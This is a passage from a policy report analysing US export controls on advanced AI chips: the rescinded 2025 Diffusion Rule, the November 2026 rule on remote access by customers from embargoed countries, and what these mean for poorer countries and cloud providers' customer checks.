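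To stop companies from multiplying their allowance through subsidiaries, the bureau defined the recipient as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, but it did not explain how this applied to public bodies. If officials had treated the state as the parent of every public university and ministry, a country's whole public sector would have shared one allowance of 1,700 chips a year. That would still have covered most plans of the kind the UN has in mind, but someone would have had to keep a national count of the chips.

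The exemption was arguably also too loose. Its definition prevented a smuggler from using many subsidiaries, but not from setting up companies with no visible link to each other. Epoch AI's figure of $3 billion in chips apparently smuggled through Malaysia equals about 75,000 H100s at the same assumed price. Around 44 front companies, each with a signed statement, could have bought that many in one year. The advance notices would have helped officials spot these companies, though a careful smuggler could have avoided the notices by keeping every shipment under 202 chips.

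### Approved data centres

Operators that wanted more chips could seek approval as a "validated end user". The US government approves such a buyer once, and sellers can then ship to it without a licence for each shipment. The programme had served buyers in China and India. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened it to data centres in countries that were not under an arms embargo but to which exports of advanced chips required a licence. The Diffusion Rule then split the data-centre approval in two.

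Companies based in the top tier could apply for universal approval, which allowed them to build data centres in any country outside the bottom tier. Others could apply for national approval, which covered one country at a time. The bureau promised to decide complete applications for universal approval within 30 days "as appropriate", but set no such target for applications for national approval.

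An applicant needed a good record on security and human rights, or at least a credible plan for each. It could have no ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence bodies named in US export rules. It had to disclose most investment from embargoed countries and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based there. In practice this meant mostly Chinese equipment, which is common in African and Asian networks. An applicant for national approval also had to submit a list of current and potential customers and explain how it could prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

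The rule based its security duties on those for US government systems. Each year, an accredited outside assessor had to certify that the data centre met requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest US standard for commercial cloud services that hold unclassified government data. The server area could not have windows, and guards had to patrol at all hours unless the site had an intrusion alarm and a response time of 15 minutes. The operator also needed equipment to detect tampering, plans to stop anyone from seizing the chips, and a secure chain of custody for each shipment. Under the vetting rules, anyone who had worked for the government of an embargoed country should not receive unescorted access, so a Sudanese engineer who had worked for a ministry in Khartoum could not have run the machines alone. The core security duties were to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan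 Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

In return, approved operators could install far more chips than the ordinary cap allowed. A company with national approval could have about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025, and this limit was to rise every quarter to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau estimated that these limits would keep such clusters about a year behind the largest training clusters. A company with universal approval had no fixed chip limit, but it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

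| Route into a middle-tier country | Maximum, in H100s | Counted towards the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | 1,700 per recipient per year | Apparently not |
| Ordinary licence | 50,000 per country for 2025–2027, or up to 100,000 with government assurances | Yes |
| National approval | 40,000 per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Universal approval | 7% of the company's total in any one country | Apparently not |

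The rule also covered government assurances, but inconsistently. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in one place that it "may" seek an arrangement with the host government before granting national approval, and in another made such an arrangement a condition of eligibility. If either government later ended the arrangement, the operator could lose its approval. A company in a poorer country could therefore have met every security requirement and still have had to wait for its own foreign ministry to agree to an arrangement.

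### Would the caps have held back poorer countries?

The cap was far above any demand most poorer countries were likely to have by 2027, though critics argued that the rule would keep these countries from developing their own AI. If the UN fund raised its full $3 billion and spent a quarter of it on chips, it could buy about 18,750 H100s for all its recipients combined. The cap allowed a single middle-tier country more than twice that number. The proposed African fund is much larger, at about $1.1 billion per country, but even if all of it went on chips, each country could buy only about 28,000 H100s.

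Shared facilities would also have fitted within the small-order allowance. In the earlier estimate, each of 92 vulnerable countries could buy about 204 H100s. Eight of them could have pooled their shares in one centre within a year's allowance, provided that none was under embargo. A ninth country's share would have taken the total slightly over the limit, but the centre could have received the rest the following January.

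Rapid growth changes this only for countries that already had a fair number of chips. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Stanford HAI measured for the world, a country would have needed about 1,400 H100s at the start of 2025 to reach 50,000 by the end of 2027. A country that started with 500 would have had about 18,000. Electricity would also have been a limit. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, 50,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts continuously, which many of the poorest countries could not spare.

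The complaint is much stronger for large middle-income countries. India or Brazil could plausibly have wanted more than 50,000 chips, but the cap was uniform. However, companies with universal approval could add their own compute, so the cap did not limit a country's total. By the Epoch AI and Stanford HAI figures given earlier, the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute average the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s each. One such company could have placed 7% of that in India, or about 170,000, which is more than three times the cap on ordinary licences. To use its full 25%, a company would have needed at least four middle-tier countries, but it had no particular reason to choose poor ones.

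So the cap restricted ownership of large numbers of chips more than access to them. Indian researchers could have rented chips from an American cloud in Mumbai, but an Indian company that wanted to build a comparable facility would have had to open its customer list and staff records to US officials. People who think of compute mainly as a service may find this tolerable, but it is nearly the whole problem for a government that wants control over its own AI infrastructure.

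The bureau set no cap amounts for after 2027, although supporters could point out that the caps were temporary and that the bureau planned to review them every year. A data centre takes years to build and longer to pay for, so an investor in a growing market would have had to guess whether the cap would grow too. That uncertainty could have discouraged projects well below 50,000 chips, so a cap could have done harm even if it was never reached.

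For the poorest countries, the cost of complying with the rule is a stronger objection than the caps themselves. The bureau expected the rule to produce about 800 additional submissions, and estimated that a licence application would take 29.6 minutes and a licence exception an hour and a half. Those estimates cover the form but not the legal work behind it. If that work costs $20,000, it adds 5% to an order for ten H100s and about 0.03% to an order for 1,700. The text also made compliance harder for sellers, for example by giving two different sets of dates for the half-yearly reports from approved data centres. Ordinary licences were difficult for buyers that depend on aid, because the applicant needed a purchase order or firm contract before applying and the licence would usually last only one year, while public tenders often run late.

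The rule also ranked countries. It put ten EU members in the top tier and the rest below them, although goods move freely within the EU. A German company that wanted to send advanced chips to a Polish customer would have needed an exemption or a US licence. Governments in the middle tier could read the published list as a judgement on how far Washington trusted them, and they had no clear way to appeal. A poor country could feel as slighted as Poland, even if it had little demand for chips. The ranking might also have had practical effects, since a government that resents its place on an American list has more reason to consider Chinese hardware or to join a body like WAICO.

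### Why the government dropped the rule, and what remains

By spring 2025, few of the people affected by the rule defended it. The Department of Commerce decided not to enforce it amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. In its announcement, the department gave mainly commercial and diplomatic reasons, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. It did not argue that 50,000 chips were too few for a poor country.

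The announcement left the legal text in place. The bureau told its enforcement staff not to apply the requirements due on 15 May and promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In its regulatory agenda for that spring, it mentioned rescinding only "portions" of the rule. It sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the original rule nine months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). For a year and a half, sellers had to work with a worldwide licence requirement that was still in the regulations but that officials had promised to ignore. Morrison Foerster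 also notes that it was unclear whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance were still valid.

The caps, the tiers and the small-order exemption are now gone, but the exception for manufacturers survives. The status of the programme for approved data centres is less certain. It began with a separate rule in 2024, so the end of the Diffusion Rule does not by itself abolish it. The split into universal and national approval, and the amounts attached to each, came from the 2025 rule and have probably gone. However, the November 2026 rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the programme, and its summary contains no mention of abolishing or renewing it. An operator would need to check the current section 748.15 before relying on the programme.

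The loss of the small-order exemption affects only countries whose buyers need a licence. These include five countries, Indonesia and Brazil among them, that the bureau added to the licence map in November 2026. Under the 2025 rule, a university in Jakarta could have imported eight H100s with a signed statement and an email, but its supplier must now apply for a licence.

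## The November 2026 US rule on AI chips and rented computing power

The licence requirement for the university in Jakarta comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security put into force on 19 November 2026. The rule has two main controls. The first requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries. The second requires a licence to send them to a data centre, in any country, that provides large amounts of computing power to organisations from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A Kenyan company can ordinarily import H100s without a licence, but under the second control its supplier needs one if it knows that the company will rent a thousand of them to a firm from Shanghai.

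The rule is "interim final", which means that it binds sellers while the Bureau of Industry and Security collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual round of comments beforehand, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Foreign governments and cloud customers therefore had no formal chance to object to the 132-page rule before it was issued. The bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this before, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This arrangement may also make licence decisions harder to predict, because the bureau has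 to interpret a text that others wrote.

### Where a chip needs a licence

With the Diffusion Rule gone, the countries subject to the licence requirement are much the same as in 2023. The new rule restores the requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

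The World Bank classifies Singapore as high-income and the other four countries as upper-middle-income, but they matter to poorer countries partly as places to put shared facilities. A regional centre for Timor-Leste, Laos and Cambodia might well work better in Malaysia than in any of those three, because Malaysia has a large data-centre industry. The centre's supplier would now need a licence.

The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The seller must then report to the bureau, monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in São Paulo with H100s without a licence, while a supplier needs a licence to deliver eight to a Brazilian university. This makes renting from an American company easier than owning the machines, which requires going through the slower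 licensing process. The difference may not matter to a government that only wants its researchers to have computing time.

The bureau has sometimes exempted foreign buyers by name. In August 2026, before the new rule, the export regulations listed organisations in the United Arab Emirates that could receive certain advanced chips without a licence, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*. A similar list of universities in Indonesia or Brazil would remove most of their burden without exempting every buyer in either country.

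The table sorts 74 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income or lower-middle-income in July 2025, using the Country Group lists as they stood at the end of 2025. Italics mark countries that were then on the United Nations list of least developed countries.

| Status | Low-income | Lower-middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| D:5: licence needed, with the strictest review | *Afghanistan*, *Central African Republic*, *Democratic Republic of the Congo*, *Eritrea*, North Korea, *Somalia*, *South Sudan*, *Sudan*, Syria | *Haiti*, Lebanon, *Myanmar*, Nicaragua, Zimbabwe |
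| D:1 or D:4 only: licence needed | *Yemen* | *Cambodia*, Egypt, Jordan, Kyrgyzstan, *Laos*, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Outside these groups: no destination licence | *Burkina Faso*, *Burundi*, *Chad*, *Gambia*, *Guinea-Bissau*, *Liberia*, *Madagascar*, *Malawi*, *Mali*, *Mozambique*, *Niger*, *Rwanda*, *Sierra Leone*, *Togo*, *Uganda* | *Angola*, *Bangladesh*, *Benin*, Bhutan, Bolivia, Cameroon, *Comoros*, Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, *Djibouti*, Eswatini, Ghana, *Guinea*, Honduras, India, Kenya, *Kiribati*, *Lesotho*, *Mauritania*, Micronesia, Morocco, Namibia, *Nepal*, Nigeria, Papua New Guinea, Philippines, São Tomé and Príncipe, *Senegal*, *Solomon Islands*, Sri Lanka, *Tanzania*, *Timor-Leste*, Tunisia, Vanuatu, *Zambia* |

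The United States lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia in late 2025, but a seller still needs a licence because Cambodia is also in D:1. Ethiopia is missing because the World Bank had temporarily left it unclassified. The Commerce Department's list did not include Ethiopia, but the State Department had restricted arms exports to it since 2021, and the State Department's list prevails if the two differ. A supplier would be wise to ask the bureau before sending chips there. A single notice can move a country between groups, as happened to the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, so a supplier has to check the list on the day of the sale.

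Fifty of the 74 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh, India and most of sub-Saharan Africa, need no destination licence. Of the 44 least developed countries, nine are in D:5, three more need a licence because they are in another group, and 31 (including Tuvalu, whose income is too high for the table) need none. Export law therefore does not stop universities in most of the world's poorest countries from buying H100s, but they usually lack the money, the electricity or a supplier.

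The nine countries in D:5 have about 300 million people in total, and officials have applied a presumption of denial to chips going there. The middle group may be better off. If the bureau has restored the 2023 presumption of approval along with the old country groupings, a hospital in Pakistan or Laos is more likely to face paperwork and delay than refusal.

Licence status also affects companies that design chips. When a plant makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that the US government has not approved, the plant must presume that the chip is a controlled one for data centres. The designer and the plant can overcome that presumption with certain evidence, but the new rule gives them fewer ways to do so if the designer or its parent company is in a country that needs a licence. A young chip company in Vietnam or Indonesia could find it harder to get its own design made, even for a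 modest product. This matters little for compute pledges today, because few involve designing chips, but it makes one way of reducing dependence on Nvidia harder.

### Chinese-owned buyers in third countries

The ultimate-parent requirement covers owners rather than the destinations on the map. It dates from November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Whether it still applied later became unclear for a while, by accident. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations, as *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains. When the government then promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, a seller could argue that the requirement no longer applied.

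The bureau rejected that argument in its guidance of 31 May 2026. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not suspend the requirement. The bureau did not tell legitimate operators of existing data centres to switch off their chips.

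The ownership requirement applies to the poor D:5 countries as well as to China. If a Congolese bank opens a small AI centre in Nairobi, its chip supplier needs a licence, although a Kenyan bank there could buy the same chips without one.

One large gap remained after May, because a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could still buy advanced chips and rent all of them to a Chinese laboratory.

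### The limit on renting

The gap was deliberate. In January 2009, the bureau advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, describes this history and concludes that the new rule narrows the old position without fully overturning it.

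The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to the movement of chips. A seller needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to customers headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is close to the practical effect but not quite the law.

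Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can provide to these customers before it needs a licence. These figures use Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that take a data centre over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 |
| The faster version of the B200 in Nvidia's GB200 systems | 40,000 | 301 |

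The limit does not rise as chips improve. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 chips, so four racks are just under the limit and five exceed it.

This is a lot of computing power for a vulnerable country, but not for a frontier laboratory. At $2.50 an hour each, 758 H100s would cost about $16.6 million a year to rent, roughly twice what each of 92 vulnerable countries would have for all its compute if the UN raised its full $3 billion. A frontier laboratory running them continuously at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic would need more than five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But the bureau is also worried about the use of finished models, for example in cyber-attacks or weapons research, and 758 H100s could run a powerful model for a great many users.

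The limit counts only the computing power that goes to customers from D:5 countries and Macau, so a data centre with 10,000 H100s and no such customers doesn't need a licence under section 744.24. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that the low threshold covers almost any AI data centre, which is true only if a data centre's total computing power is counted.

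The bureau's method of adding up the total is harder on small customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Many large clouds work like this. The firm advises operators to consider keeping the chips that serve D:5 customers separate from the rest, which suggests that all D:5 customers count together. Suppose a data centre in Johannesburg already rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, and a university in Kinshasa asks for 60. The university's request would bring the total to 760 and the operator would then need a licence, so it would be cheaper to turn the university away.

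The limit also applies to computing capacity, not total use, so a Sudanese team could exceed it by spending $1 million in credits within about three weeks, but not by spreading the same amount over a year.

### Knowledge, later changes and existing customers

Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it if a seller deliberately avoided finding out. A chip exporter therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip plants to investigate their customers, including whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau own any part of them, directly or indirectly.

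The test applies at the time of the sale. If the buyer had no such customers or plans, and the seller had no reason to suspect otherwise, the seller did not need a licence under this control. If the data centre later starts to provide more than the limit to D:5 customers, its owner, its operator or whoever transfers the chips must get a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. A development bank that pays for a regional centre in West Africa should therefore find out who will use the centre when it opens and who will be allowed to rent its spare capacity five years later.

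Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence. AIAIAI.FYI gives the last day as 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a less specific penalty than a fine but a serious one for an operator that needs new chips every few years. Chips already in transit on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, if they meet certain conditions.

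Officials will review applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. For the poor countries in D:5, this is more lenient than the policy on buying chips. If a Sudanese ministry wanted to buy 800 H100s for use in Khartoum, the application would face a presumption of denial. If it rented them from a data centre in Nairobi instead, the operator's application would face no such presumption, and a rental below the limit would not need an application under this control. Renting is now a much easier legal route for these countries, although separate US sanctions can still block particular customers.

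The rule excludes only one type of use, "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social media company shows its users. The bureau excluded them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. A Chinese retailer could rent several thousand H100s abroad for this purpose without a licence. The rule has no similar exclusion for weather forecasting, disease surveillance or teaching, which are at least as harmless and usually appear in compute pledges. A D:5 government would rarely need enough chips for this to matter, but a large regional weather service might.

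The exclusion could also be difficult to police. Noah Tan (2026) observes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy. An operator that wants to rely on the exclusion will need some evidence that its chips are used for something the exclusion covers, such as recommending shoes to shoppers.

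### Do universities, ministries and charities count?

The bureau's summary of the rule refers to customers as "companies", but its more detailed explanation says the control covers computing power for an "entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in D:5 or Macau. Law firms have repeated both versions. A public university in Kinshasa could rent any number of chips without affecting its provider if only companies count, but it would be in the same position as a Chinese technology firm if every entity counts.

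The wider reading is probably right, and a careful provider will certainly adopt it. "Entity" is the more precise term and appears in the description of the control itself. The bureau has also long applied the term to more than businesses. Its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations includes universities and government institutes. A narrow reading would leave out Chinese military universities, which the bureau is very unlikely to have intended. The bureau describes only one exclusion, for recommender systems, so a university, ministry or charity from a D:5 country should assume that it counts.

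The rule applies according to where an organisation has its headquarters, whatever the nationality of the people using the chips. A Sudanese student at the University of Nairobi is therefore using a Kenyan institution's computing power, and a charity with its head office in London can rent chips for its own staff in Somalia without becoming a Somali customer. The rule is less clear when the charity rents them on behalf of a Somali ministry, because the control covers direct or indirect access "to or for" an entity from D:5. The same question would arise if a UN agency in New York bought cloud time for a government in Port-au-Prince. It is safest to count the computing power under the organisation that ends up using it.

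Even combined, these customers will rarely come near the limit. If the four-country centre of about 815 H100s from the earlier estimate were in Nairobi, users from D:5 countries would have to occupy 93% of its capacity at once before the operator needed a licence for remote access. A small university faces more risk from sharing a provider with large Chinese customers, or from a provider deciding that no customer from an embargoed country is worth the trouble.

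### Chinese rentals and smuggled chips

There is good evidence that Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad, and until November most of them were not breaking the law. Noah Tan collects several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used remote access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and at least eleven organisations with links to the Chinese state had sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries.

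If INF Tech's chips were B200s, they had a total TPP of about 83 million, almost seven times the new limit. Tencent's deal was for 45 times the limit. These customers are very different from a health ministry with a translation model, and both would still have exceeded a much higher limit.

Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is for data centres in Southeast Asia, which would be around 15% of all the computing power available to China in 2026. She herself estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. The figure rises to 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese, so the range partly reflects secrecy in the industry.

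Smuggling is harder to measure. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that in May 2026, US authorities publicly identified a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme. They alleged that it had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Stan reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Both cases are so far allegations. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s, or 14 times the number that Epoch AI's $3 billion figure for Malaysia would buy. The two estimates don't cover the same routes, but the gap is wide enough to warrant caution about both.

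Renting and smuggling call for different remedies, and the rule treats them separately. The section on remote access deals with rental contracts that were legal. The licences for five countries are meant to keep chips where buyers said they would stay. Together, the cases explain why four Southeast Asian countries are on the list. None of the cases involves Brazil, and the phrase "higher-than-normal risk" is too general to explain why Brazil is listed.

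### Objections to the rule

For poorer countries, the rule's most obvious fault is that it uses D:5 as its list of dangerous customers. The bureau says it aims to keep foreign militaries and intelligence services from using American chips to train and run advanced models. Haiti and the Central African Republic are in D:5 because of armed conflict and instability, and neither has a laboratory that could train such a model. A defender of the rule could reply that the limit is high enough not to affect these countries, and that if any embargoed country were left off the list, front companies could register there.

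The first reply is fair. The second is weaker because the bureau has already used a shorter list. Its January 2026 rule on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China requires applicants to name remote users from only eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (Federal Register, 2026). None of these is a least developed country. If section 744.24 used the same list, the university in Kinshasa would no longer count towards anyone's limit, but every Chinese customer still would.

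Checking ownership is difficult for everyone. Before the rule came out, Fulcrum pointed out that Chinese technology companies often have several layers of holding companies in places with little transparency, and that these structures change through mergers. Data-centre operators and regulators in Southeast Asia often cannot get current information about them. A new provider in Accra or Dhaka may not be able to hire a compliance department, as a large American cloud company can, and could end up refusing any customer whose ownership it can't trace quickly. Noah Tan notes that US government auditors have found the bureau stretched by its existing work on hardware exports, so much of the checking will fall on providers.

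Operators also complain of uncertainty. A company with several sites has to work out whether they are "linked". Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese users "significant but contestable", and an operator could face questions about a contract that the bureau's published opinions allowed when it was signed. The rule is also easy to misread. Johnson, who covers technology policy professionally, described the new restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, when they apply to data centres anywhere that serve customers from those countries. The bureau will settle some of this when it answers the comments, but small providers have to decide on their customers now.

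Another argument is that the controls will push data centres towards Chinese chips. Noah Tan considers this plausible in the long run, because compliance raises the cost of using American hardware. In the short run, data centres have little to switch to. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips 55% to 75% below that of the H100, and Chinese suppliers have few to export. The argument is stronger over five or ten years, and a government planning a national data centre has to think that far ahead.

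Before the rule, there was also a case for leaving the gap open. American intelligence agencies could learn something from Chinese use of American clouds, and Washington could use the threat of closing the gap as leverage only once. It has now used that leverage, or at least offered to negotiate over it. Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened a response within a day or so of the announcement. The two governments could relax the remote-access limit as part of a wider deal, in which poorer countries would have no say.

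### How governments and lenders responded

Of the five governments, Malaysia's appears to have reacted most openly. On 24 November, it advised data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). *The New York Times* had reported that a company called Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice covers only the seven companies, but it gives them no allowance of 758 chips. Malaysia had already tried to show that it could control diversion by introducing a permit in July 2025 for exporting or transshipping powerful American AI chips, but Washington still put it on the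 list.

The other four had given no comparable public response by early December, though their interests are fairly clear. Fulcrum judged that Singapore already had strong export controls and more room to manoeuvre, while the Bangkok case had put Thailand under political pressure. Thailand is exposed mainly through its data centres' Chinese customers, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026). Indonesia, which hosted INF Tech's chips, has a similar problem. Brazil has less publicly recorded Chinese-linked capacity and may have the best case for removal from the list.

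All five have reason to be careful, because the bureau has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system or sanctions on individual companies. The warning applies to every country. A government in Ghana, Zambia or Senegal, where Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators, could lose its licence-free access because of what one foreign tenant does. For a small exporter of clothing or coffee, import restrictions could cost far more than any compute pledge is worth.

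Lenders responded to the rule faster than most governments. Banks increasingly want proof of a US licence before they release money for chips, which affects part of the $48 billion in data-centre loans in Southeast Asia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that SemiAnalysis said Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If a university consortium and a data centre with Chinese tenants in the same country both need a licence, a bank has little reason to treat them differently, so a publicly funded project may have to wait for its loan as well as its chips.

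If Chinese tenants leave, operators in Malaysia and Thailand will have spare chips and loans to repay. They might then rent the chips more cheaply to customers from Bangladesh, Nepal or the Philippines, who don't count towards the limit. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices and whether American cloud companies take over the empty space. If they do, customers from these countries may not get lower prices.

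### Remote access bills in Congress

The control applies only to chip exports, so it does not cover data centres inside the United States. A sale of chips to an American company in Virginia is not an export, even if a Chinese company then rents them. Noah Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably used this route too, though less, because the US government can monitor them more easily at home. Now that the rule covers overseas data centres, the domestic route becomes more attractive.

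The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by changing the definition of an export to include remote access. Providers in the United States and abroad would have to verify their customers if the bureau issued rules under the new power, and could face civil and criminal penalties. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024 as part of a larger set of bills on China, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026, a revised version had passed the House with support from both parties but had not become law. Industry groups and some foreign governments opposed it.

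The bill would leave the bureau to set any limit in TPP and choose the countries. The bureau could keep the present threshold, raise it, or require a licence for even a single rented chip. The November rule does not cover a researcher in Khartoum who rents eight H100s from a data centre in Virginia, both because her use is small and because the chips never left the United States. Under the bill, whether she needed a licence would depend on how the bureau wrote the next rule.

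## How cloud providers identify and screen customers

The November 2026 rule requires data centres outside the United States to do "robust due diligence" on their customers and the customers' owners. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not specify how large an owner's stake must be to require a check, or which documents are acceptable. Providers therefore have to design the checks themselves, and cautious checks can exclude customers whom the law allows.

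### One customer, step by step

Suppose a university in Kinshasa wants to rent 16 H100s for 30 days to adapt a speech-recognition model to Lingala for use in clinics. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the job costs $28,800. The university applies to an American cloud company to use its data centre in Johannesburg. The company has to follow US sanctions law because it is American, and US export rules because it uses controlled chips.

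| Step | What happens | Position under US law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The university sends its registration papers, address and officers' names | The provider must know where the customer has its headquarters; the choice of documents is company practice |
| Ownership | The provider looks for a parent body or outside owners | Required by the November rule |
| Payment | The university pays by card, bank transfer or donated credits | Company practice |
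| Purpose | The university describes its project | Mostly company practice, though export law forbids knowingly supporting certain weapons and military uses |
| List checks | The provider compares names with US sanctions and export lists | Sanctions law bans dealings with blocked persons, whatever the amount |
| Monitoring | The provider tracks the number of chips and hours | Necessary for staying under the limit of 12 million TPP; otherwise company practice |
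| Records | The provider files the contract and the results of its checks | Five years for transactions under export rules, ten under sanctions rules |
| Reports | The provider tells the government about certain customers | No general duty to report a new customer; providers must report blocked property |

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) has the most detailed public list of what a provider might collect, written with very large customers in mind. For the institution, Egan and Heim suggest proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number, governing documents, and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, they add date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number.

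A beneficial owner is someone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. This definition suits companies better than public universities. Nobody owns shares in the university in Kinshasa, so the provider has to decide whether to enter the rector, enter the minister of education or leave the field blank, which an online form may not allow.

The provider can record the university's stated plans but can't easily confirm them. Egan and Heim note that some clouds sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents the provider from seeing a customer's data. The provider does know which chips the customer ordered, how they are networked and how long they run. Sixteen linked chips running for a month fit a fine-tuning job but would look unusual for a project described as a website.

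Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its usual line of business, but rate this check's effectiveness as low. The university would pass easily because universities do research, but a front company could also pass by calling itself a research institute.

Providers have the least discretion over list checks, because an American company can be penalised for serving a blocked person even unknowingly. Wars in D:5 countries have put many names on the US lists, and a rector who shares a name with a militia commander may have to wait while someone compares their dates of birth. Providers elsewhere use American lists too. In November, for example, CNA reported that Malaysia had advised its data centres about seven blacklisted companies.

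The November rule does not cover chips rented inside the United States, but a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have covered them.

### The proposals and rules behind the checks

American officials first wanted to identify cloud customers because hackers often rent servers under false names. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud infrastructure providers verify who was opening accounts. Egan and Heim proposed extending this idea to AI in 2023, when providers did not have to verify customers before renting them advanced chips.

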